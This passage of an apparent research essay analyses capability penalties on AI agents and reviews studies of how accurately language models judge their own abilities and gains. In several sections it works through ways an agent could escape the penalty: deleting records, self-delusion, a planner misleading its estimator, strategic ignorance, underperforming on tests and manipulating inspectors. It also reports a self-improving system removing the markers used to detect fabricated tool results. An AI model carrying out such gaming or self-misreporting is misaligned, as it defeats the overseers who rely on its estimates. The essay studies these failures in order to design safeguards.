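| Take the conveyors, then delete the records | 40 | 10 | 35 |

Judged by the agent's belief in the morning, the gain is 30 even if the agent later forgets it, so deleting the records achieves nothing and the agent sorts by hand. The motive to delete them returns when a later belief sets the charge and the agent plans for the total it will receive. Designers could create this situation by accident, for example by asking the agent for a new estimate every evening, deducting it from the day's reward and training the agent on the result.

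Scoring plans by present beliefs offers protection, but it may also lead an agent to try to preserve its predictive model, including the model's mistakes.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that control their own evidence. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and its environment. The agent can program the box to replace anything it would have observed with something else. They considered four idealised agents, modelled on AIXI:

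- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes. It programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent wants to observe a particular result as soon as possible. It programs the box to show that result once this is quicker than achieving it.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something easy to predict.
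- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It does not use the box constantly, because the box would hide the part of the world it still has to learn about.

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward the agent would get without using it, where 1 is the maximum. Then:

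value of trying to use the box > P × 1

value of not using it < P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The agent therefore tries the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems.

If the penalty depends on the agent's later beliefs, an agent with a delusion box would show itself poor results on its own speed tests. The prediction-seeking agent suggests a less obvious danger. If designers reward an estimator only for accuracy, and it can affect the agent's ability, it has a reason to make that ability easy to predict, for example by making the agent fail every test.

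The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the trap because its only goal is knowledge, so it is not a model for an agent that sorts parcels. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes this objection and looks for a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with other goals. Belief-based rewards, an idea that Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard, offer some protection, because an agent that remembers programming the box knows that the picture is false and doesn't change its belief. A belief-based penalty protects against crude tricks in the same way. To lower the penalty, the agent must also forget what it did, or find evidence that misleads it even though it remembers.

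### A planner that misleads its own estimator

Self-deception is easier to understand in an agent made of parts than in a single mind, which would seemingly have to both know and not know the same thing. Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately crude design with two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem aims only for accurate beliefs. The instrumental subsystem pursues the agent's goal and relies on those beliefs to measure its progress. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic subsystem, it may start to deceive the latter to improve its own apparent results.

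In a penalised agent, the instrumental subsystem would be the planner and the epistemic subsystem would be the estimator. Suppose the estimator works from the agent's last ten test runs. A weak planner only finds ways to sort parcels, but a stronger one may discover that the penalty falls when the tests run while the conveyors are off. The estimator would then stop working well, even though only the planner had changed.

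This is adversarial Goodhart, in which an intelligent agent manipulates a measure. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is harder to notice than other forms of Goodhart's law while optimisation is weak, because the manipulation starts only once a system is capable enough to carry it out. Good results in early tests of a penalty could therefore be poor evidence of how the system will behave later.

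They accept that real subsystems are unlikely to be separate agents with their own goals, but they advise against designs that depend on their parts staying about equally powerful. A capability penalty is especially vulnerable to this problem because an upgrade may improve the planner but not the estimator.

### What a false belief costs

A false belief can also hurt the agent. If the parcel-sorting agent expects to sort only 15 parcels on the second day, it may have too few parcels brought in. The third premise of the argument then partly fails, because the agent loses some of the benefit of its real gain.

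Suppose the agent understates its gain by b. This saves λb in charges and costs kb²/2 in bad planning, where k measures how much the agent's plans depend on the estimate. The cost is quadratic because small departures from the best plan usually do little harm, while larger ones do disproportionately more. Then:

net benefit = λb − kb²/2

The net benefit of a bias b is greatest when b = λ/k, where it equals λ²/(2k). With λ = 1 and k = 0.1, the best bias is 10 parcels, which saves the agent 10 points and loses it 5, for a net benefit of 5. Doubling λ doubles the best bias and quadruples the net benefit, so a heavier penalty gives the agent a stronger reason to misjudge itself.

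For the conveyors, the result depends heavily on k:

| k | λ above which the agent sorts by hand |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | None |

In the last row, a bias of 30 parcels removes the charge but loses the agent 0.04 × 30²/2 = 18 parcels. The remaining 22 parcels are more than the 20 from sorting by hand, so no value of λ deters the agent.

If a separate estimator supplies figures only for the penalty, k is zero, because the planner keeps its accurate beliefs and a false figure in the estimator does not harm its planning. Ring and Orseau's agents show the same contrast. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace its reward signal without changing its other observations, so it can still reason about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose their information about the world.

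Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about sensors. An agent that shares observations with its reward function has a reason not to tamper with them, because it may need the information itself. It loses that reason if the reward function uses different observations. Designers who separate the estimator from the planner, perhaps to protect the estimator, therefore also remove the agent's reason to keep it accurate.

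If the designers knew k, they could add λ/k to every estimate. The agent would still understate its gains by the same amount, so the correction would cancel the error. But k is likely to differ between actions, and no fixed correction works when k is zero.

The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker applied similar reasoning to people in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so slight optimism makes them happier at once, while the bad decisions it causes do little harm. The best belief is therefore somewhat too optimistic. A penalised agent has the opposite incentive, to underestimate its own gains.

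### Choosing not to know

An agent can also reduce its penalty by staying ignorant, without holding any false belief. Under Good's theorem, a free observation never lowers an agent's expected score, but the theorem assumes that the score depends only on what the agent does and what happens. When the score also depends on what the agent believes, a free observation can lower the expected score.

Suppose an upgrade brings a gain of either 0 or 10, with equal odds, and the agent could test it before taking it. Without a test, its believed gain is 5. At λ = 1, three ways of charging for believed gain give these results:

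| Charge | Untested | Test shows 0 | Test shows 10 | Average if tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole believed gain | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the part above 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The whole gain, up to a maximum of 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A proportional charge gives the agent no reason to avoid the test. A charge that applies only above 6 discourages testing, because the agent pays nothing if it skips the test and 2 on average if it takes it. A charge with a maximum encourages testing.

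The problem remains even if the agent can decline the upgrade after a bad result. If the upgrade earns 4 points, then under the threshold charge the agent scores 4 without the test. With the test, it scores 4 half the time. The other half, it gets a bad result and scores 0 whether or not it takes the upgrade.

A penalty that applies only to increases, such as Turner's 2020 version, would have the same flaw if it depended on the agent's later beliefs. An upgrade that is equally likely to add 5 or take away 5 has an expected gain of 0, so the agent gets no penalty if it takes the upgrade without testing it. If it does test the upgrade, the penalty is 5 for a gain and 0 for a loss, which averages 2.5.

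An agent that designs its own tests may do better still. Suppose the gain is 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, and the designers make a fixed deduction whenever the believed gain is above 6. Without a test, the believed gain is 8, so the deduction is certain. The agent could choose a test that always reports a small gain when there is none, and also does so 37.5% of the time when the gain is 10. The probability of that report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. After it, the probability that the gain is 10 falls to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the believed gain is 6 and there is no deduction. The agent therefore avoids the deduction half the time, compared with 20% of the time with a perfect test, and its beliefs are always correct given the evidence. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed such tests in 2011, for situations in which one party tries to persuade another.

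Economists have also explained why people might avoid information about themselves. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that someone who gives too much weight to immediate pleasure may prefer to stay uninformed. For example, a person who overestimates the dangers of smoking may avoid learning the true risk because knowing it could lead their later self to smoke more. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in 2002 that people who tend to give up too easily may avoid or forget evidence of low ability, because confidence keeps them working.

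In both theories, the motive comes from a conflict between a person's present and later selves. A penalised agent can have a motive without this conflict, because the penalty itself makes some knowledge disadvantageous. Such an agent also benefits from underrating itself, whereas the people in Bénabou and Tirole's case benefit from overrating themselves.

Designers can remove the reward for ignorance by treating an untested upgrade as if it brought the largest plausible gain. Under the threshold charge, the agent in the first example would then incur a charge of 4 without the test and 2 on average with it. However, the agent would turn down some harmless upgrades that nobody can test.

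### When training rewards low self-estimates

These arguments all concern an agent that pursues the penalised objective and predicts how its beliefs will affect its score. A system can also come to underrate itself without this reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so if low self-estimates earn more of it, a language model may learn to produce them as it learns a writing style. Scoring plans by present beliefs does not prevent this, because training selects the behaviour, rather than the model's planning.

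Such training might change what a model believes about itself, or only what it reports. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the two can differ. Changes in the tone of a prompt consistently raised models' stated confidence and weakened its link with the probabilities they computed internally. An instruction to make the stated confidence match those probabilities had no significant effect.

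Incentives in a prompt can also alter the answers themselves. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared prompts that praised caution with prompts that praised competence on the same questions, using one model, GPT-OSS-20B. Praising caution reduced confident errors and modestly improved accuracy when the model reasoned at length. Praising competence made answers shorter and confident errors more common.

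Training on statements about oneself can have broader effects. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, each on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions used for each copy expressed one belief about the self, for example that the speaker is incapable or capable.

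The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with several types of question that the training had not covered, such as how they would cope with a situation and how they would explain it. The models chose answers matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained to react as if incapable were also about three to six times as likely as those with the opposite training to reply "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly.

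These models copied examples and received no reward for a low estimate, so the study doesn't show that they had a motive to underestimate themselves. It does suggest that teaching a model to describe itself as weak may be harmful, because the model could perform below its ability on ordinary work while retaining that ability.

### Evidence that incentives shift self-assessment

No experiment described here charged a system for its own estimated gains. The closest evidence comes from systems with other incentives.

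In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had six language models from 2025 bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and schedule. A client model chose the winner from the public bids alone, and an auditor model compared the bids with the profiles. The bidders then reviewed what had happened and rewrote their own instructions. When the rules didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after this step, and the share of its statements that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%.

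The researchers also asked the bidders to judge whether their own statements had been deceptive. When the models had rewritten their instructions freely or with guidance to be honest, they all identified every deception the auditor had found. When the guidance favoured deception, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified only 67% of its own deceptions and Qwen3-Max-Preview 70%. Neither model ever labelled an honest statement as deceptive. Ying and colleagues interpret the failures to identify deception as self-deception, in which the agents came to see their tactics as legitimate.

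These results only weakly support the argument about capability penalties. Competition alone made the agents more deceptive but did not affect how well they recognised their own deception. Their self-assessments got worse only when the researchers had steered them towards deception. A model that has learned to deceive clients may also deceive a researcher who asks about its deception, even if it judges itself correctly. The agents were also judging their honesty, not their ability, and the contest gave them a reason to overstate to others how capable they were.

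Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, in which a reasoner starts from the conclusion it wants and plays down whatever counts against it. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B to prefer, for example, a larger reward later over a smaller one now. They then told the model to follow written principles that favoured the opposite choice. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to fit its trained preference. This happened whether they trained it to take risks or to avoid them. A penalty might similarly shape how a model reasons about its own gains, but the experiment did not test this, and the model is small and old.

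The evidence on confidence is more direct, though there the usual incentive is to claim too much. Standard training for reasoning models gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess scores as well as knowledge and admitting doubt scores nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on questions that require facts from several passages, then tested it on six other sets of questions. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after. The increase is modest, and calibration error changed much more when they altered the reward.

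### Rewarding accurate estimates

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best expected result to someone who reports the true one. A common example is the Brier score:

score = −(q − y)²

Here q is the stated probability of success, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores −0.21 on average and reporting 0.5 scores −0.25.

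Damani and colleagues added this score to the usual reward for correct answers. On the type of question used in training, the calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the usual reward. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On the six other sets, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46.

The balance between the two rewards matters. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The model could get a near-perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating a confidence near 0. It had made the outcome easy to predict, as the prediction-seeking agent did with its delusion box.

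A reward for correct answers prevents this only if it is large enough. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the Brier score has weight w, and the model has a probability p of being right. If it reports p honestly, then

expected reward = p − w × p(1 − p)

With w = 1 this equals p², which is always positive, so the model scores best by trying. With w = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model then does better by giving up on hard questions and reporting zero confidence, which scores 0. In one test with w = 2, accuracy on hard questions was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. On easy questions the figures were 53.0% and 62.7%.

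Tan and colleagues also show that some proper scoring rules penalise overconfidence more heavily than equally large underconfidence. Models trained with those rules tended to be less overconfident than others. Designers of a capability penalty could choose a rule that instead penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

A scoring rule doesn't remove the motive to underestimate if the system making the estimate is also penalized for the gain it reports. Suppose an agent loses λ for each parcel of estimated gain, and w times the squared error once its real gain is known. The bias formula applies with k = 2w, so the agent does best by understating its gain by λ/(2w). At λ = 1, this is 10 parcels if w is 0.05 and 1 parcel if w is 0.5.

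Designers could instead train an estimator only for accuracy and keep the penalty out of its training, but the planner would still benefit from feeding it misleading evidence. The data would also lack the real gains from upgrades that the agent declines, because nobody observes them.

### Feedback the agent cannot influence

Manipulating the evidence works best when all of it passes through the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, information about how good a situation is comes from that situation, so a corrupted situation can look better than it is. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an alternative called decoupled feedback, which Everitt and others proposed in 2017, where the information comes from elsewhere. An agent can then learn correct values even if some of that information is corrupt.

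Suppose the parcel-sorting agent has tampered with the meter in its own depot, and the meter now shows a gain of 5 when the true gain is 30. If two other depots with the same conveyors report gains of 29 and 31, the median of the three figures is 29, which is close to the true gain. This works if the agent can't tamper with most of the meters and the other depots are similar. For an upgrade that no one has used before, designers could test a copy of the agent in a place the original can't influence.

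The designers could also base the charge on the agent's whole history. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function with access to every past action and observation can, in principle, stop rewarding an agent as soon as it departs from a policy that reliably does the job. Because the agent deleted its records, such a function could charge it the full 30 for the conveyors. But if the function accepts only one known policy, the designers might as well program that policy directly. A more flexible version would have to detect every way of hiding a gain.

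### Measurement by outsiders

The most thorough remedy is to base the charge on the agent's measured output instead of its beliefs. People could count the parcels it sorts on the second day and deduct λ for each one above the 10 it would have sorted by hand. The agent could then hide its gain only by sorting fewer parcels, which would mean giving up the benefit.

This also changes what the agent wants to believe. If it convinced itself that the conveyors were worth only 5 extra parcels, the charge would still be 30, and any bad planning that followed would hurt the agent with no benefit in return. The agent needs an accurate forecast before it acts, to decide whether the conveyors are worth the later charge.

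Counting parcels shows only the ability that the agent uses for its task. Outsiders would need tests to find its unused abilities, and the agent may deliberately underperform on them, which would mislead others even if the agent judged itself correctly. Outsiders would also need to know how many parcels the agent would have delivered without the gain. If they asked the agent, it would have a reason to say 35 instead of 10. A copy of the agent without the upgrade would give a better baseline.

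A count also comes too late to stop the agent from becoming more capable. If the gain itself is dangerous, outsiders have to estimate it beforehand, and they face the same difficulties in predicting a more capable agent. Having people judge the gain also gives the agent a reason to influence them. An agent whose penalty depends on inspectors' conclusions could try to change those conclusions, just as Hibbard's agent might alter people to make them easier to please. It could mislead the inspectors without impairing its own plans.

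## How accurately models and people judge their own abilities and gains

An agent under a capability penalty has to estimate how well it performs now and how well it would perform after a change. Most experiments have measured whether a language model can predict its success on a single task, which is simpler. A few recent ones examine predicted gains.

Predictions of success can go wrong in two separate ways, through poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate tasks the model will solve from tasks it will fail. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that solves 35% of its tasks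 and estimates a 35% chance of success every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

### Predicting success before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, the researchers showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks, warned it that failure could have very serious consequences, and asked how likely it was to solve each one. Each model attempted the tasks separately. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most could tell the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't better than chance. More capable models were less overconfident only within the Claude family. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this test so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate.

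The second experiment attached money to the predictions. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task. It could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for a correct solution or lose $1 for a wrong one. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn $4.50 per sequence.

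Each model could see its earlier results and was told that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence. Yet on the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above one half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and its profits rose, although it got no better at distinguishing tasks it could do from those it couldn't. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

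Each model nevertheless accepted contracts fairly consistently when its stated probability was above some threshold and declined them otherwise. Because the models were averse to risk, a small drop in stated confidence could lead them to decline many more contracts. This consistency is mildly encouraging for a capability penalty, because it suggests that an agent with a distorted estimate would also make bad choices.

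### Estimates during and after the work

The third experiment used 499 tasks. In each, a model had up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, to fix a reported fault in a real software project. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also argues for predicting eventual success, because a long task has many valid routes and it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

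The models' instructions prioritized accurate estimates over solving the task, yet all ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed, so their AUROC improved at first and later fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than models without it.

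In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder software tasks. One agent attempted each of 100 tasks, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read the files but not run the code. In one version of the test, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

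| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

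The estimating agents were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished work than before the attempt. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC after the attempt runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so it may have been doing no better than guessing.

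Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but not always for the same reason. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about as much for good solutions as for bad ones, so the search added no information about which solutions were good. Rescaling its original estimates gave better calibration than the search did. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, which suggests they found real faults. As with GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the differences between good and bad solutions were not statistically significant.

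The estimates also depended on when the agent was asked. When the estimating agent looked at unfinished attempts, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. The estimate fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by 38 on attempts that failed, so the drop did not predict failure. In the earlier experiment, Claude Sonnet models had become more confident as they worked. One possible reason for the difference is that those models were judging work they were still doing, while here a separate agent read the record. A penalty that compared estimates from different stages of a job could therefore register a large gain or loss when the agent's ability had not changed.

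### Results from later in 2026

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compares models' predicted and actual success rates on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models for such work, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

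The errors were larger on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model was to choose only conjectures that it gave itself a 50% chance or better of settling within two sessions. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine over the following three weeks.

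Estimating 50% for every problem would have given a better Brier score than the model's own estimates. The estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to try, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and only 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues found that it often mistook a promising reduction of a problem for a full proof.

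Selection probably accounts for part of the gap. The model chose the problems and kept only those with high estimates, and estimates selected for being high tend to be too high (the optimizer's curse). The experiment also covers only one model in one field, and some of the nine solutions used related methods, so they are not nine independent successes.

### How overconfidence can hide a gain

A capability penalty depends on the difference between two estimates, so what matters is how overconfidence changes when the agent does:

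estimated gain = real gain + (overconfidence after − overconfidence before)

An agent that overrates itself by the same amount before and after an upgrade still estimates its gain correctly, because the errors cancel. If the upgrade makes the agent less overconfident, it underestimates the gain.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks in the test by Kaddour and his co-authors, but estimated its success rate at 77% after attempting them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an upgrade raised its actual success rate to 60% and its estimate to 85%.

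| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade (invented) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Predicted success | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Overconfidence | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.30 |

The agent would be much more capable and better calibrated, but a penalty on the predicted gain would apply to only about a fifth of the real gain. Subtracting a fixed correction from both predictions doesn't help. If the designers took 0.55 off each, they would get 0.22 and 0.30, which still differ by 0.08.

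The problem is worst for an agent that already predicts near-certain success. Gemini 3 Pro's predictions before the attempts averaged 99%, so even a large upgrade could raise that average by at most one percentage point. Good discrimination does not prevent this, because AUROC depends only on how one version of the agent ranks its tasks. Halving every estimate would leave AUROC unchanged.

Something similar has happened with real models. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal tasks. The results in *Blind Spots* imply these approximate figures for the two models:

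| | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success, easier tasks | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| Predicted success, easier tasks | 80% | 77% | −3 |
| Actual success, harder tasks | 22% | 32% | +10 |
| Predicted success, harder tasks | 63% | 56% | −7 |

The training made the model more capable but lowered its estimate of its success, so a penalty on increases in believed ability would have been zero. The model had become less overconfident, and nothing suggests that it had a motive to underrate itself. Each version rated only itself, so the comparison mixed two estimators, as in the earlier example of the parcel-sorting agent's upgrade.

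When the model stays the same and only the tasks change, the errors cancel much better. Actual success was 10 to 24 points lower on the harder tasks than on the easier ones, depending on the model. Overconfidence was only 2 to 3 points higher, so each model's predictions captured most of the fall. This supports using one fixed estimator for both sides of the comparison. But these models could read descriptions of the tasks they were comparing, and a later version of oneself may be much harder to judge.

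Overconfidence can also shrink without any improvement in self-knowledge. If a model always predicts a 75% success rate and its actual rate rises from 30% to 70%, its calibration improves greatly, but its estimated gain is zero. Better calibration in newer models is therefore not evidence that they can detect their own gains.

### Forecasting the effect of a code change

Some agents improve themselves by editing the program that controls how their language model uses tools, keeps notes and checks its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the original Gödel machine's requirement to prove that each change is beneficial. Instead, it tests each changed version on coding tasks and keeps working versions in an archive as starting points for further changes. Its success rate on one set of software tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

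A system like this measures its gain after the change, so it needs no forecast. For some software upgrades, designers could test the new version in isolation and then decide whether to install it. But the more capable version would already exist during the test, and the results would be reliable only if the test were sound. In one case, the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that its designers used to detect made-up tool results, which improved its score without stopping it from making up results.

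Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added forecasts to HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the part that proposes changes can also edit itself. Their forecaster is a separate program that calls a language model. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a change to its code.
2. The forecaster reads the proposed change, the current version's results and the record of earlier changes. It gives a probability for each possible outcome on each test task, such as a correct solution, a wrong one or an unfinished run.
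3. The system adds up these forecasts into a predicted score and subtracts the forecaster's average past error.
4. If the result is below the current version's actual score, the agent sees the forecast and may revise its change once.
5. The system tests the new version whatever the forecast, and records the prediction beside the result.

Every five rounds, the agent also proposes an edit to the forecaster. The system adopts the edit only if the edited forecaster predicts the next five results better than the current one does. This is a practical way to let an agent edit its own estimator, because the agent can't adopt a new forecaster merely by preferring it, and the test uses results that did not exist when the agent wrote the edit.

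Over 40 rounds on coding tasks, the system with forecasts found better agents than HyperAgents and found them sooner. On 166 tasks that neither system had used for training or selection, the starting agent solved 16.3%. The typical improvement was 13.25 percentage points with forecasts and 5.42 without. Xie and colleagues also compared the two systems by the best score reached so far, averaged over the run. On this measure, the forecasting system led by 46% when both systems ran the same number of rounds. Forecasting used far more computation, however, and the lead was only 11% when both systems used the same amount.

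It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the forecasts. A system that revised every change once, without any forecast, did slightly worse than the forecasting system, as did a system that kept its original forecaster throughout. But each system had only five runs, and both differences were well within the range of chance.

The forecasts improved with experience. The edited forecaster beat the current one in 19 of 28 comparisons on new results. On a fixed set of early changes, the final forecasters' errors were 9% to 24% smaller than the original forecasters', depending on the type of task. In a separate test on 15 changes, the forecaster's error was 16% lower when it was given the code change than when it was given only the earlier version and its history. It was therefore using information about the change itself, which an estimate of capability gain requires.

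In one coding example, an edit lowered the forecaster's error score from 0.617 to 0.595. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one that gave each of the four possible outcomes a 25% chance would score 0.75, so the forecasts were useful but far from precise.

This is the closest existing test of the skill that a capability penalty requires, but it differs from the penalised case in several ways. In the coding runs, the forecaster used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the agent solving the tasks used o3-mini, so a stronger model was predicting a weaker one's results. Only the code around the models changed. The published accuracy figures measure errors in predicting outcomes on individual tasks, and a small average error per task could still produce a large error in the total gain. The system also used its forecasts to increase gains. If it were penalised for predicted gains, it could use the same feedback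 to revise each change until the predicted gain was small.

What a forecaster learns from one kind of change can carry over to another. A forecaster trained on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped an agent learn to grade mathematics. On 100 new grading tasks, agents that started with this forecaster were typically 4 percentage points more accurate than agents that started with an untrained one. A designer with no record for a new kind of upgrade might therefore start with a forecaster trained on other kinds.

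### Training a model to predict itself

A model might give better estimates if it were trained on its own record. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) first tested how much models know about themselves without such training. They measured 12 models on nine sets of tests, such as how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. In one test, which concerned ability, each model predicted which academic subjects it would answer correctly most often.

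The figures below are correlations between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | All tests | Ability by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model's account of itself, with the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Its account of AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
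| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models predicted themselves no better than they predicted AI agents in general. On the ability test, other models' results were by far the best predictor of a model's own results, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour and higher ability when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A capability penalty would push ability estimates down, since a high estimate would count against the model.

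For a well-known kind of upgrade, designers might therefore learn more from its effects on other agents than from the agent's own forecast. Other agents' results are a less useful guide where models differ. The models shared nearly all the reliable variation between subjects on the ability test, but on tests of how agents follow policies, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model.

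In an older study, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o, the strongest, how well they would predict outcomes in 31 datasets. The smaller models' ratings of their own skill were almost unrelated to their results, and GPT-4o's tracked its results somewhat better. A simple outside measure, how widely a model's predictions varied from case to case, was a better guide than the model's self-ratings for all four models.

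Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour to predict their habit of agreeing. This habit is how much more readily a model endorses a statement when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". All four became better at predicting it on kinds of question they had not seen in training. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

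But the training also changed the habit. The average change ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B, where 1 is the difference between always and never showing the habit. After training, Llama-3.3-70B was partly describing its old behaviour. Gemma-4-31B changed little, so after one round of training it described its new behaviour almost accurately.

The models also learned only narrow skills. A different kind of training raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting features of its next reply, such as its second word, from 46% to 74%, but hardly improved its reports about its general tendencies. None of the training consistently improved the models' predictions of their ability in each subject.

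The experiment did not concern capability gains, but it shows a practical problem with an estimator that shares its weights with the agent. Training the estimator on the agent's record can change the agent and so make the record out of date. Designers could measure the agent again and repeat the training until its behaviour stops changing, or they could use a separate model as the estimator. A separate model avoids this but, as the previous section explained, gives the agent less reason to keep the estimate accurate.

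### Developers' estimates of their own speed-up

People can also misjudge their gains badly. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. They expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with the tools than without them.

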